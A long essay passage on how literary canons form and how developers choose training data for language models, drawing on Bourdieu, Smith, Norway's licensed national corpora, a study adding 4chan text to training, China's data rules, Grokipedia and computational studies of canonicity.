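In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the American literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith attacked the other support of the traditional canon, the test of time. "Nothing endures like endurance," she wrote. In her account, a new poem suits some readers well, for whatever reason, and printers reissue it a little more often than its rivals, so more people come across it. Teachers set it, younger poets imitate it, and critics use it to show what a good poem is. Readers brought up this way acquire tastes that fit the poem, and when something in it starts to look brutal or silly, they explain it away as irony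 or as the manners of the age. After a few centuries, the people judging the poem have partly learned from it how to judge poems.

This is a problem for Levinson, who uses survival to identify masterworks. But such feedback only enlarges an advantage that a work already has, and Smith's own account starts with a poem that suited somebody. Feedback also explains continuous fame much better than it explains a return from neglect. John Donne's poems circulated little for most of two centuries, yet twentieth-century readers took them up.

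Raymond Williams, a railway signalman's son who taught at Cambridge, had described the same process earlier, with more interest in what it leaves behind. In *The Long Revolution* (1961) he separates the lived culture of a period, which is fully available only to the people who lived it, from its recorded culture and from what he calls the selective tradition. He points out that nobody, even at the time, read every nineteenth-century novel. Selection starts at once, and later generations go on selecting by their own interests, so a "tradition" is partly a record of what its keepers needed. In *Marxism and Literature* (1977) he argued more bluntly that a dominant group uses its version of the past to make the present look inevitable.

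Williams drew a practical conclusion that Bourdieu's theory lacks. He thought libraries and universities should look after the whole record, not just the part that seems relevant, because no one can tell which discarded works a later generation will want. Common Crawl still has the web pages that GPT-3's filter dropped, so the harm is smaller than it would be if those pages disappeared.

### Whether the origin of a taste can discredit it

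Even if Bourdieu is right that people who love the *Well-Tempered Clavier* mostly learned to love it at home or at school, that doesn't show they are wrong about it. Most people who can do long division learned it from a teacher, and children from comfortable homes probably learn it sooner, but their answers are still correct. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from.

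We can't check a taste for Bach the way we can check long division, though, so most of the evidence has to come from the agreement of good judges. Hume hoped that the judges' individual weaknesses would cancel out, but they do so only if they differ. If ten critics attended the same lectures, their agreement is closer to one critic's opinion than to ten independent ones. Bourdieu's survey therefore weakens the argument for Bach that rests on educated people's agreement, but it gives no reason to think Bach is worse than Strauss.

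A social origin can't discredit one taste more than another, either. The workers who chose the *Blue Danube* also learned to like it somewhere. If having a social cause counted against a preference, it would count against theirs and Bourdieu's own, and the ranking would not change. Bourdieu more or less admits this when he writes that "there is no way out of the game of culture".

The figures also fit two different accounts of what education does. Schools may teach people to say they like Bach to make a good impression, or they may teach people to hear what is in a fugue, in which case the better-educated respondents knew something the others did not. Bourdieu says that a listener who lacks the code "feels lost in a chaos of sounds and rhythms", which assumes there is something to decode and is close to Hume's demand for practice. A questionnaire that asks people to choose from a list of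 titles can't separate the two accounts. An experiment could, if it taught listeners the code without the prestige, or hid other people's opinions from some of them, as the Music Lab experiment did with pop songs.

Smith rejected the inference that her argument makes all judgments equal, which she called the egalitarian fallacy. A person can deny that any poem has value apart from all readers and circumstances, and still argue that one poem will serve some readers better than another. This position is reasonable, but it means that a committee choosing texts has to decide who the texts are for, and for what purpose, before it can rank them.

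Bourdieu's theory also gives ordinary people too little agency. Gartman argues in *Culture as class symbolization or mass reification* (1991) that it reduces culture to class symbols and abandons the idea that people can use culture to change the class system as well as reproduce it. History offers some support for his criticism. In *The Intellectual Life of the British Working Classes* (2001), Jonathan Rose collected the memoirs of miners, weavers and servants who read the classics, often without gaining any school qualification for it. Many drew radical conclusions from what they read. When a journalist asked the first large group of Labour members of Parliament in 1906 which books had influenced them, Ruskin and Dickens were among the authors named most often. These men were using approved authors to challenge the people whose privileges the canon supposedly protects.

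### Snobs and omnivores

If high taste consists mainly of rejecting other people's tastes, high-status people should avoid popular culture. Peterson and Kern (1996), in *Changing Highbrow Taste*, looked for such people in two large American surveys, from 1982 and 1992. They counted as highbrow anyone who liked both classical music and opera and named one of them as a favourite. Of 11,321 respondents, 354 qualified, and only 13 of those liked no popular or middlebrow music. On average, highbrows liked 1.74 of five "lowbrow" kinds of music (country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues) in 1982 and 2.23 in 1992, by which time they had overtaken the other respondents. Peterson and Kern concluded that snobs were giving way to "omnivores" with broader tastes.

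Later surveys cast doubt on the trend. Rossman and Peterson (2015), in *The Instability of Omnivorous Cultural Taste Over Time*, added data from 2002 and 2008 and found that the typical respondent liked two out of ten kinds of music in every year except 1992, when it was three. They concluded that either broad taste was a fad or changes in the questionnaire had produced the rise. The pattern is different for highbrows alone. Brisson found that they liked an average of 2.32 lowbrow kinds in 2002, and either 2.43 or 2.03 in 2008, depending on whether "rock" means old records or new ones. He also found that half of the people who named jazz as their favourite in 2008 had not listened to any in the past year. There were only 34 of them, but this suggests that some respondents were describing the sort of person they wished to be.

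The absence of strict snobs is better established than the trend, and it rules out a crude version of Bourdieu's theory. It is less clear whether it contradicts the version he wrote. In his own table, people with the best degrees chose Brassens, a popular singer, more than twice as often as workers did, and hardly ever chose Petula Clark, so they liked some popular culture but were selective about it. In "Anything But Heavy Metal" (1996), which used American data on what people dislike, Bethany Bryson similarly found that educated people rejected fewer kinds of music than others did, but that the kinds they did reject were those whose fans had the least education.

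Broad taste can therefore be a mark of status too. Johnston and Baumann (2007), who studied American gourmet food, observe that a person can now signal high status by knowing Appalachian bluegrass and 1930s Cuban music as well as Wagner. Li, in *Distinction in China*, surveyed 1,048 people in the largest Chinese cities and interviewed 21, and argues that foreign pop music has become a form of cultural capital there. Peterson and Kern had already suggested that omnivores listen to country music differently from its fans, because omnivores know its history and great performers and can place it in context.

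A theory that counts both snobbery and openness as distinction risks fitting any evidence. It would still fail if broad taste were equally common at every level of education, or if it brought no advantage to anyone. Peterson and Kern's data support the theory on the first point. In 1992, highbrows liked an average of 7.5 of 17 non-elite kinds of music, against 4.8 for other people, and had about two more years of education. Testing the second point requires evidence about jobs, marriages and friendships, which a list of favourite music does not provide.

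### A school for models, and borrowed polish

Bourdieu was writing about people, so applying his argument to language models is an inference. Several institutions together do for a model what a single French lycée did for his respondents. A quality filter with a cut-off most resembles his competitive examination, because a tiny difference in score can decide whether a page enters the corpus. Post-training, which sets the tone of a model's answers, resembles the part of an education that teaches manners. When Anthropic's engineers noted whether an author was famous, they were partly relying on the earlier judgments of critics, teachers and publishers.

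The family advantage at issue here belongs to the people who wrote the model's training text. A page resembles Wikipedia or a published book partly because its author learned to write that way, at home or at a good school, so a filter that favors the resemblance may also favor that upbringing. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues later tested this on American school newspapers. Guillory's correction applies before any filtering, because people who never learned to write at length, or never had the means to publish, leave no text to filter. Adding a few neglected authors to the reference set would not include them.

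Models also let people produce elegant prose without learning to write it. Bourdieu said that nobody can acquire embodied capital at second hand, and strictly speaking that still holds. A man who has a model write his job application is no more cultivated than one who hires a speechwriter. But Bourdieu also wrote that the owner of a machine can draw on other people's embodied capital "by proxy". This used to mean paying someone a salary, but a model can now be a passable proxy for very little money.

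Good prose will probably lose some of its value as a sign of education. Peterson and Kern speculated that the arts had lost value "as markers of exclusion" in a similar way, because rising incomes, wider schooling and the mass media had opened elite taste to more people. The change in prose would help people who have been ignored because of their accent or spelling, but everyone who borrows the style would be using one that a fairly small group of engineers and raters approved.

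Guillory ended his book by imagining a society in which everyone had access to the means of making and enjoying culture. He thought people there would still judge some works better than others, but that being judged worse would do people less harm. An AI model brings that society slightly nearer when someone who has had no music lessons asks it how a fugue works and then spends a winter listening to Bach. Because she has put in the time herself, she has gained cultural capital in Bourdieu's strict sense.

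Polished prose written with a machine's help may well have the opposite effect. On Bourdieu's theory, people with cultural capital respond to imitation by changing the signs that set them apart. They might come to value conversation, where no machine can help, or rough prose that shows no machine was used. Employers who can no longer learn much from a well-written letter may give more weight to the name of the applicant's university, which would make a school credential more valuable.

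## The case for several canons or for breadth

If every selection reflects its selectors' taste, a developer can bring in more selectors or select less. Supporters of several canons want each community to choose the texts for the models it will use. Supporters of breadth want to train a model on nearly everything, including bad writing, and have people correct its behaviour afterwards. A person could hold both views, since both reject the idea that one small group can choose the best texts for everybody. But the two views have different problems, and researchers have tested parts of both.

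### Why no corpus represents everyone

Developers who find that a model knows little about some group usually look for more text by or about that group. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, object that this approach treats the gap as an oversight, when it usually reflects who had power. Their examples include the archive of slavery, where slaveholders, traders and courts wrote most of what survives. Collecting more text will not recover what enslaved people would have written. Jessica Marie Johnson, a historian in the group, borrows the "null value" that marks an empty field in a database to keep a place for people whose stories nobody can recover.

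The group concludes that generative AI can never be "representative", and that making a dataset is always a political act, because someone has to choose the texts, label them and set the limits. It advises developers to stop trying to build a representative dataset and to write down whose perspective the data reflects.

The claim that a corpus is never representative is too strong for some purposes. A random tenth of the newspapers printed in Oslo last year represents all the newspapers printed there that year, but it doesn't represent what people in Oslo think, because most of them wrote nothing in a newspaper. Developers are tempted to make the broader kind of claim, and the argument does hold against that. Still, corpora need not be equally lopsided, and a developer can reasonably try to make one less so.

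Klein and colleagues also argue that not all training data is equivalent. Developers tend to treat texts as interchangeable, valuing them by what the finished model can do with them. The group mentions *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay, written in a historical Jamaican dialect full of dropped syllables and accent marks. A scholar has to learn the dialect and some Caribbean history to read it, while a training program processes it as a few thousand tokens of unusual spelling. The group wants each dataset to record details such as the date, genre and origin of its texts, and it wants more small models built with experts for a single purpose. Ted Underwood and his collaborators, for instance, are training one only on nineteenth-century English to run counterfactual experiments on the past.

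Klein and colleagues also want communities to be able to refuse the use of their material. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has a licence that keeps its language model and training data under Māori control. Fan fiction is a harder case, because its writers post their stories on the open web but expect only a small circle to read them. Klein and colleagues tell researchers to ask whether they are authorised to use such material, but do not explain who can give permission when members of a community disagree. A community choosing its own canon would face that question constantly.

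### What libraries have built

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library. It contains 242 billion tokens, about four-fifths as much text as GPT-3 processed in training. The Institutional Data Initiative, the Harvard group that produced it, wants to give the public "leverage in the AI ecosystem" by publishing what libraries hold.

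Harvard's librarians acquired these books to meet the needs of an American university, and nobody picked them as the best. Google began scanning the collection in 2006, and copyright law then excluded most twentieth-century books. Cargnelutti and colleagues detected 379 languages across the whole scanned collection, but English, German and French supply three quarters of the tokens. Of the volumes with a usable date, 89 per cent come from the years 1820 to 1920. A model trained only on these books would answer questions about railways much better than questions about aeroplanes. The team also warns users about the racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the books.

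A companion collection from the Boston Public Library has a rather different bias. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* describes nearly 1.5 million newspaper scans from 1795 to 1930, with more than 16 billion tokens. The collection includes papers in Yiddish, German, Swedish and French. The makers labelled each item by type, such as news, advertisement or birth notice. These labels are close to the record-keeping that Klein and colleagues ask for, and they let a later developer keep an advertisement for a patent medicine without treating its claims as reliable medical information.

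Norway has tried to measure how much a national collection improves a language model. After publishers and authors complained to the government in late 2023 about the use of their work, the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much that work helped. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each. The main comparison was between a model trained on a base corpus of 40 billion words, with no copyrighted books or newspapers from publishers, and one trained on an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included them. Both trained for the same number of steps. The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73 per cent higher on average over 28 Norwegian tasks.

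The team then gave the base model extra training on particular kinds of protected text.

| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

These gains probably overstate the benefit of the added text a little, since the base model did not get the extra training. The model given fiction scored lower than the base model despite that advantage. However, the tasks included translation, summarising and reading comprehension, and none involved writing a story. The model given fiction also produced especially varied text, so Anthropic's note that fiction improves prose may be true as well. The two organisations wanted different things from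 a model, and novels may suit one purpose even if they are useless for the other.

When the team began with Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, the protected Norwegian text made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of text matters more than its quality, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data already contained similar text. Either way, a national canon appears to matter less when it comes late in a model's training.

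The government went ahead and funded one. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) is a contract between the library and the body that represents Norwegian authors and publishers. It states that "global technology giants" dominate AI, largely through unlawful copying, and that Norway wants models based on Norwegian and Sámi language, history and culture. The state pays 45 million kroner a year for newspaper text, and books are not included. The library decides which publications each model is trained on, while rightsholders can withdraw their work from future training. The library also made it a condition that whatever remains after withdrawals be "representative in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period". Klein and colleagues would presumably object to the word "representative", but the clause would let the library demand new terms if, for example,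 every tabloid withdrew and only the serious papers stayed.

In May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of models built on Google's Gemma 3. The library used the licensed newspapers only to make about 10,000 small training tasks, such as writing a headline, and reported slight gains. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reports that new versions in August also used newspaper text in pretraining, and that ministers at the launch presented the work as language policy as much as technology policy.

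National canons can be as narrow as the American one they are meant to correct. The National Library of Norway's *Freely available documents from Norwegian state institutions (Målfrid 2026)* (2026) lists 2.6 billion tokens from 720 government web domains. Norwegian in its two written forms accounts for 78 per cent and English for 22 per cent. Northern, Lule and Southern Sámi together come to about 3.1 million tokens, or 0.12 per cent, so the corpus has about 180 times as much English as Sámi. A Sámi reader might fairly object that it neglects her language just as American collections neglect Norwegian. She could ask for a Sámi canon, but a speaker of Southern Sámi, which has barely 415,000 tokens in the collection, could then complain that Northern Sámi dominated it. Dividing the collection further each time would eventually leave too little text to train a model.

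Several canons would still have an advantage if their faults differed, since each might then make up for the others' faults, as Hume hoped his judges would. But this requires the people who choose the canons to work independently. If ten countries each add some national newspapers to Gemma 3, all ten models still depend on Google's choice of pretraining text, and the Norwegian tests suggest that the later text may not change them much. A country that wants real independence has to pay for its own pretraining, which few language communities can afford.

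### Learning from the worst text

Hume's demand that critics compare many degrees of excellence is also an argument for breadth, since a model that has never read bad writing may have trouble recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with abusive text.

Researchers trained models of one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. For some models, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is routine. They raised the 4chan share of the training data from zero to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, while keeping the amount of C4 text the same.

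Their reason for expecting a benefit is geometrical. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and it has to fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other,

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means the concept stands apart from all others, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't fall below √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)). The team's toy model had twelve concepts and four dimensions, which gives 0.43, and in practice the average was around 0.8. Concepts that were rare in the training data had higher values, which fell towards 0.8 as the team supplied more examples.

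If a model has read very little abusive text, its internal direction for abuse may overlap with its direction for something else, such as slang or anger. Steering the model away from abuse would then also impair its use of slang. Training on more abusive text should separate the two directions, so that the model can be steered away from abuse with fewer side effects.

The team mostly used *steering* for the correction. While the model writes, a program shifts its internal activity away from the direction for abuse, at the thirty points where a simple classifier detects abuse best. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan. The abuse score runs from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

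| Correction | Abuse, clean model | Loss, clean model | Abuse, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Before correction, the 4chan model was the more abusive of the two, as expected. After even weak steering, it was less abusive than the clean model under strong steering, and it had lost much less of its general ability. The score of 2.6 is more striking, but it came with a large drop in general ability. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model assigns the actual next word only about 54 per cent of the probability it did before, on a geometric average.

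The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On a second set of prompts, the written instruction lowered the 4chan model's score to 24.8 and the clean model's only to 31.0, at the same loss. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while getting the clean model to 20.4 took medium steering and a loss of 2.72. With heavier steering the advantage disappeared. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. Training on good example answers, the ordinary first step of post-training, lowered the abuse score only from 39.3 to 37.6 when the model had been trained on 4chan. Training on preference data lowered it more, from 38.9 to 27.5. The benefit of steering also shrank once 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the corpus.

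This is good evidence that, for small models and abusive text, the cleanest corpus need not produce the best-behaved model. It is weaker evidence for training on everything, because Li and colleagues added a measured amount of one well-known kind of bad text to an already filtered web collection. They could correct the result only because people had labelled thousands of statements as abusive or harmless and the program Perspective could score the output. There are no such labels for bad prose or bad judgement that most people would accept.

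Leaving correction until post-training is also risky. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that post-training tends to bypass a model's capacity for abuse without removing it, and that later changes can reactivate it, sometimes by accident. A company that controls access to its model can watch for this, but once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can undo the correction.

A broad corpus needs a filter too, if only because much of the web is spam and duplicated pages, and every filter reflects some view of good language. Developers who relax the filter leave more of that judgment to post-training, where a few engineers and raters decide how the model should behave. Breadth therefore preserves material for many tastes, but the model's output can still reflect only one. The advantage of breadth is that developers can redo a bad correction in post-training, whereas a model trained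 without McKay's dialect poems would first have to learn the dialect.

### Two selectors with power

China's government has set its standard for training data in law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official virtues from prosperity to friendship, and to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They also call for public platforms to supply such data. Their stated aims are the healthy development of the technology, national security and the public interest. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, has compiled a "mainstream values corpus" for developers.

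A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in February 2024, turned this into a procedure. It says providers should sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. Its list of risks begins with violations of core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the socialist system, though many of the others, such as racial discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, would appear on a list drawn up anywhere. A newspaper that regularly attacked one-party rule could therefore be rejected for its politics even if its reporting was accurate. The document also asks for several sources in each language, but a provider could meet that requirement with newspapers that all give the same account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

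Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, needed no law to plan a rewrite of his chatbot's training data. In June 2025 a user of his social network X asked the chatbot, Grok, about political violence, and Grok answered that more of it had come from the right than the left since 2016. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, the answer cited government data, but Musk called it "objectively false" and complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Within three days he announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* reproduces the rest of the plan, which was to add missing information, delete errors and "then retrain on that". He justified this by saying that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked X users for "divisive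 facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

According to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Musk later said on a podcast that Grok takes a page, works out what is true, half true, false or missing, and writes a corrected version. A model that spends a long time comparing sources can catch mistakes it would repeat in a quick answer, and Wikipedia certainly contains some. But it is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. The plan began because Grok gave an answer about political violence that official figures supported and Musk rejected. If Grok's judgement is good enough to correct Wikipedia, Musk needs a reason for overruling it on that subject, and if it isn't, rewriting the corpus will spread its errors.

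Rewriting also conceals more than filtering does. When a filter drops a page, the other pages stay as their authors wrote them, so a model can still learn that historians disagree about something. If one program rewrites the whole corpus and settles every dispute, a model trained on it can't learn from the text that historians disagreed.

Outsiders can read one part of this project, Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the articles were often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia and were poorly sourced where they differed. The internet researcher Ryan McGrady told the Columbia Journalism Review that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".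 Prospect points out that it has precedents: the Great Soviet Encyclopedia set out to show the superiority of socialist culture, and its successor now supplies Ruwiki, a pro-Russian version of Wikipedia.

Norway's library, China's regulators and Musk all say they are correcting a corpus that someone else has biased, and each has a point. But the people affected have different means of objecting. Norwegian publishers can read the contract, list articles for removal every three months and take a dispute to arbitration, though ordinary readers have no comparable rights. A Chinese developer who objects to the 5 per cent rule must still follow it to offer a model to the public lawfully. Grokipedia's readers depend on xAI staying interested in maintaining it. The law professor Kate Klonick later said on a Lawfare podcast that Grokipedia had stopped updating and governing itself without any announcement.

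## Whether canons track merit and how much they change

Anyone who builds a corpus around celebrated works relies on earlier readers' choices. Hume took a work's long survival as a sign of its quality, while Barbara Herrnstein Smith attributed much of that survival to an early advantage. Both accounts predict that Homer will still be famous, so his fame is not evidence for one over the other.

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine arguing with a devoted Harry Potter fan about why the first book succeeded. Eight publishers turned it down, so its success may have been luck, but the fan can always reply that it had what people wanted. They could settle the argument by returning to the day of publication and letting events unfold again several times. Nobody can do that with novels, but sociologists have done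 something close to it with pop songs.

### Forty-eight songs in nine worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, which they described in their 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose a song from a list, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

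The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In one, visitors saw only the song and band names. In the other eight, they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and the groups of visitors differed only by chance, so the eight worlds were repeats of the same experiment.

The team measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient. If *mᵢ* is a song's share of all downloads and there are *S* songs,

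*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*| / (2*S* Σₖ *mₖ*).

With 48 songs, the measure is 0 if all songs have equal shares and 0.98 if one song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over the songs.

They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly ordered grid, then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Both times, success was more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the world without them, and it was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

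Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the world without counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. In the *New York Times* (2007), Duncan Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

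Hume would object to this measure of quality, because the teenagers downloading the songs were not true judges. Smith could object too, because visitors in the independent world had already picked up their tastes from the radio and their friends. The experiment shows that when people can see each other's choices, the crowd's favourites can differ greatly from what similar people would have picked alone. Given these objections, it doesn't show whether the songs it ranked best were any good.

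The result has held up fairly well. Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 people, who were mostly older and had different preferences, and got similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a harsher test, in which the experimenters inverted the popularity ranking and showed visitors false counts. Most songs then rose or fell in line with the false ranking. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but popularity matched appeal less closely and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

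Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where there are critics, advertisements and many more than 48 things to choose from. But their two experiments lasted 69 and 83 days, while a literary canon develops over centuries, long enough for an early mistake to grow enormously or for readers to correct it.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how they might do so. If enough people ignore popularity and choose the better option, others have reason to follow them, and the better option can go from a small minority to the lead. Whether it does depends on how the other people copy. Suppose a good novel starts with 10 per cent of readers and a worse one has the rest. In each generation, 80 per cent of readers copy a random member of the generation before, and 20 per cent try both novels and choose the better. The good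 novel's share goes from 10 per cent to 28 (80 per cent of 10, plus 20), then to 42, then to 54, so it leads after three generations. But if the 80 per cent all read whichever novel is ahead, the good one gets 20 per cent every time and never catches up.

Friends who recommend books to one another behave a little like the readers in the first case. A national syllabus is much closer to the second, because every pupil gets the leading book, as might everyone who asks the same AI model what to read. A book's survival is therefore better evidence of its merit when readers find books in many different ways than when one institution chooses for them all.

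### Predicting the canon from its wording

If early luck alone decided which books became canonical, those books would read much like the forgotten books of their time, and a program that saw only the words could not tell them apart. *Operationalizing Canonicity* (Barré, Camps and Poibeau, 2023) tested whether a program could do this with 2,960 French novels from the early nineteenth century to the early twenty-first. It counted 306 as canonical because their titles appeared on at least one of several lists, including school examinations, literary prizes and a paperback series of classics.

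The program did best when it used only very common single words and pairs of words, many of which carry little information about the plot. It never trained on other books by the author of a novel it was classifying, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the style of an author such as Balzac. Given equal numbers of canonical and other novels, it sorted 70.8 per cent correctly, against a chance level of 51 per cent. The team then counted everything by a canonical author as canonical, which gave 1,173 canonical novels. Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, rose to 74.1 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

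These figures are easy to overstate because only about one novel in ten in the full collection is canonical. At the error rates Barré and colleagues report, the program would find about 204 of the 306 canonical novels but also pick some 670 of the other 2,654, so fewer than a quarter of its choices would be right.

Some of what the program detected was probably genre. The word *commissaire*, for a police officer, counted against a novel, and the canon has hardly any sentimental or children's fiction. The program gave Flaubert's *Sentimental Education* a 91 per cent chance of being canonical and Michel Zévaco's adventure story *Borgia* 4 per cent, but it underrated George Sand and Alexandre Dumas. Barré and colleagues leave open whether the wording helped to get these novels chosen. Even if it did, the reason could be mundane, such as teachers liking prose that suits an examination question.

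Ted Underwood and Jordan Sellers had already found something similar in English poetry. In "The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige" (2016), they compared 360 volumes that prominent magazines reviewed between 1820 and 1919 with 360 drawn at random from a digital library. According to Barré and colleagues, Underwood and Sellers's program told the two groups apart with about 75 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A program trained on any quarter of the century did almost as well on the rest. Reviewers' preferences apparently changed much less over the century than histories of poetic revolutions suggest. But a review shows only that an editor noticed the book, and most of these poets are not canonical now.

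Another way to compare texts is to measure how well a language model predicts them. Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexing Canon*, did this for 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They classed 745 as canonical, using the Norton anthologies, college syllabuses, Penguin's classics series and the shortlists of major prizes. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

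exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*tᵢ* | *t₁* … *tᵢ₋₁*)),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Canonical novels | Other novels |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on news articles | 81.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 34.2 | 28.0 |
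| GPT-2, largest version | 21.8 | 17.7 |

Canonical novels were harder for all three models to predict. The largest model's lowest score was 6.6, for Charles Webb's *The Graduate*, and its highest was 229, for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. GPT-2 may have trained on some of these books, so Wu and colleagues also trained a small model on news articles alone. Its training text presumably included very little literary criticism, but it still separated the canonical novels from the others, so the difference comes from the prose and doesn't depend on the model having learned the books' reputations.

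Canonical novels tended to have more nouns and adjectives per verb, a more varied vocabulary and longer sentences. Averages on the news-trained model also rose with prestige, from 64 for bestsellers to 73 for prize contenders and 85 for books from the anthologies, syllabuses and classics series.

However, a surprising book is not necessarily a good one. Joel Chandler Harris's *Nights with Uncle Remus* also scored very high, largely because Harris spelled its dialect in a way that is barely readable. Wu and colleagues deliberately ignored publication dates, so old-fashioned language may also explain part of the gap. The groups also overlap a great deal. On the largest model, their averages differ by about 4, while the standard deviation is 7 for the other novels and nearly 11 for the canonical ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that books enter canons by chance, but they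 fit equally well whether selectors recognise good prose or have rewarded the same kind of difficult prose for a century.

### Whether canonical authors led the way

A novel might also deserve a place in the canon because it influenced what other people wrote. Feldkamp, Lassche and colleagues (2024), in *Canonical Status and Literary Influence*, looked for such influence in 838 novels from Danish publishers between 1870 and 1900. Danish critics call this period the Modern Breakthrough because fiction turned from romance and history to realism. The collection is unusually well suited to the question because it includes every original novel these publishers brought out, however obscure. The team classed 114 of the novels, by 21 authors, as canonical, using two government lists and an encyclopedia article.

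Feldkamp and colleagues used a language model to turn each novel into a list of numbers that reflects its subject and style, so that similar novels have similar numbers. They then compared the first 419 novels, up to 1888, with the later 419. The early canonical novels differed somewhat from the others of their time. In the later half, the average non-canonical novel was closer to these early canonical novels. The researchers suggest that the canonical authors set the trend, but say that better methods are needed to show that these authors caused it.

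Hindsight could produce the same pattern. The encyclopedia article is about the literature of the Modern Breakthrough, so it names the writers who began it. If Danish novelists had gone back to historical romance in the 1890s, the article might have named different forerunners.

A larger study, *Patterns of Canon* (Brottrager, Barré and colleagues, 2025), found much less evidence of leadership. It compared about 5,000 works of fiction in Danish, English, French and German on five simple features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. It linked each work to the three earlier ones it most resembled, so a work is "central" if many later ones resemble it. Canonical works should be central if other writers took them as models. The rank correlation between canonicity and centrality was at most 0.17 in English, under 0.1 in French and German, and slightly negative in Danish. A correlation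 of 0.17 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in rank.

The Danish figure is hard to reconcile with Feldkamp and colleagues' result, since the two teams used practically the same novels. The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Later Danish novelists may have taken up the canonical authors' subjects and outlook without imitating their sentences. In English, the link also varied over time, from strong in parts of the eighteenth century to close to zero for most of the Victorian period. In some groups of French novels, the most central works were melodramatic serials such as Eugène Sue's *Les Mystères de Paris*, which has much less prestige than its influence would suggest.

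### Popular authors and prestigious ones

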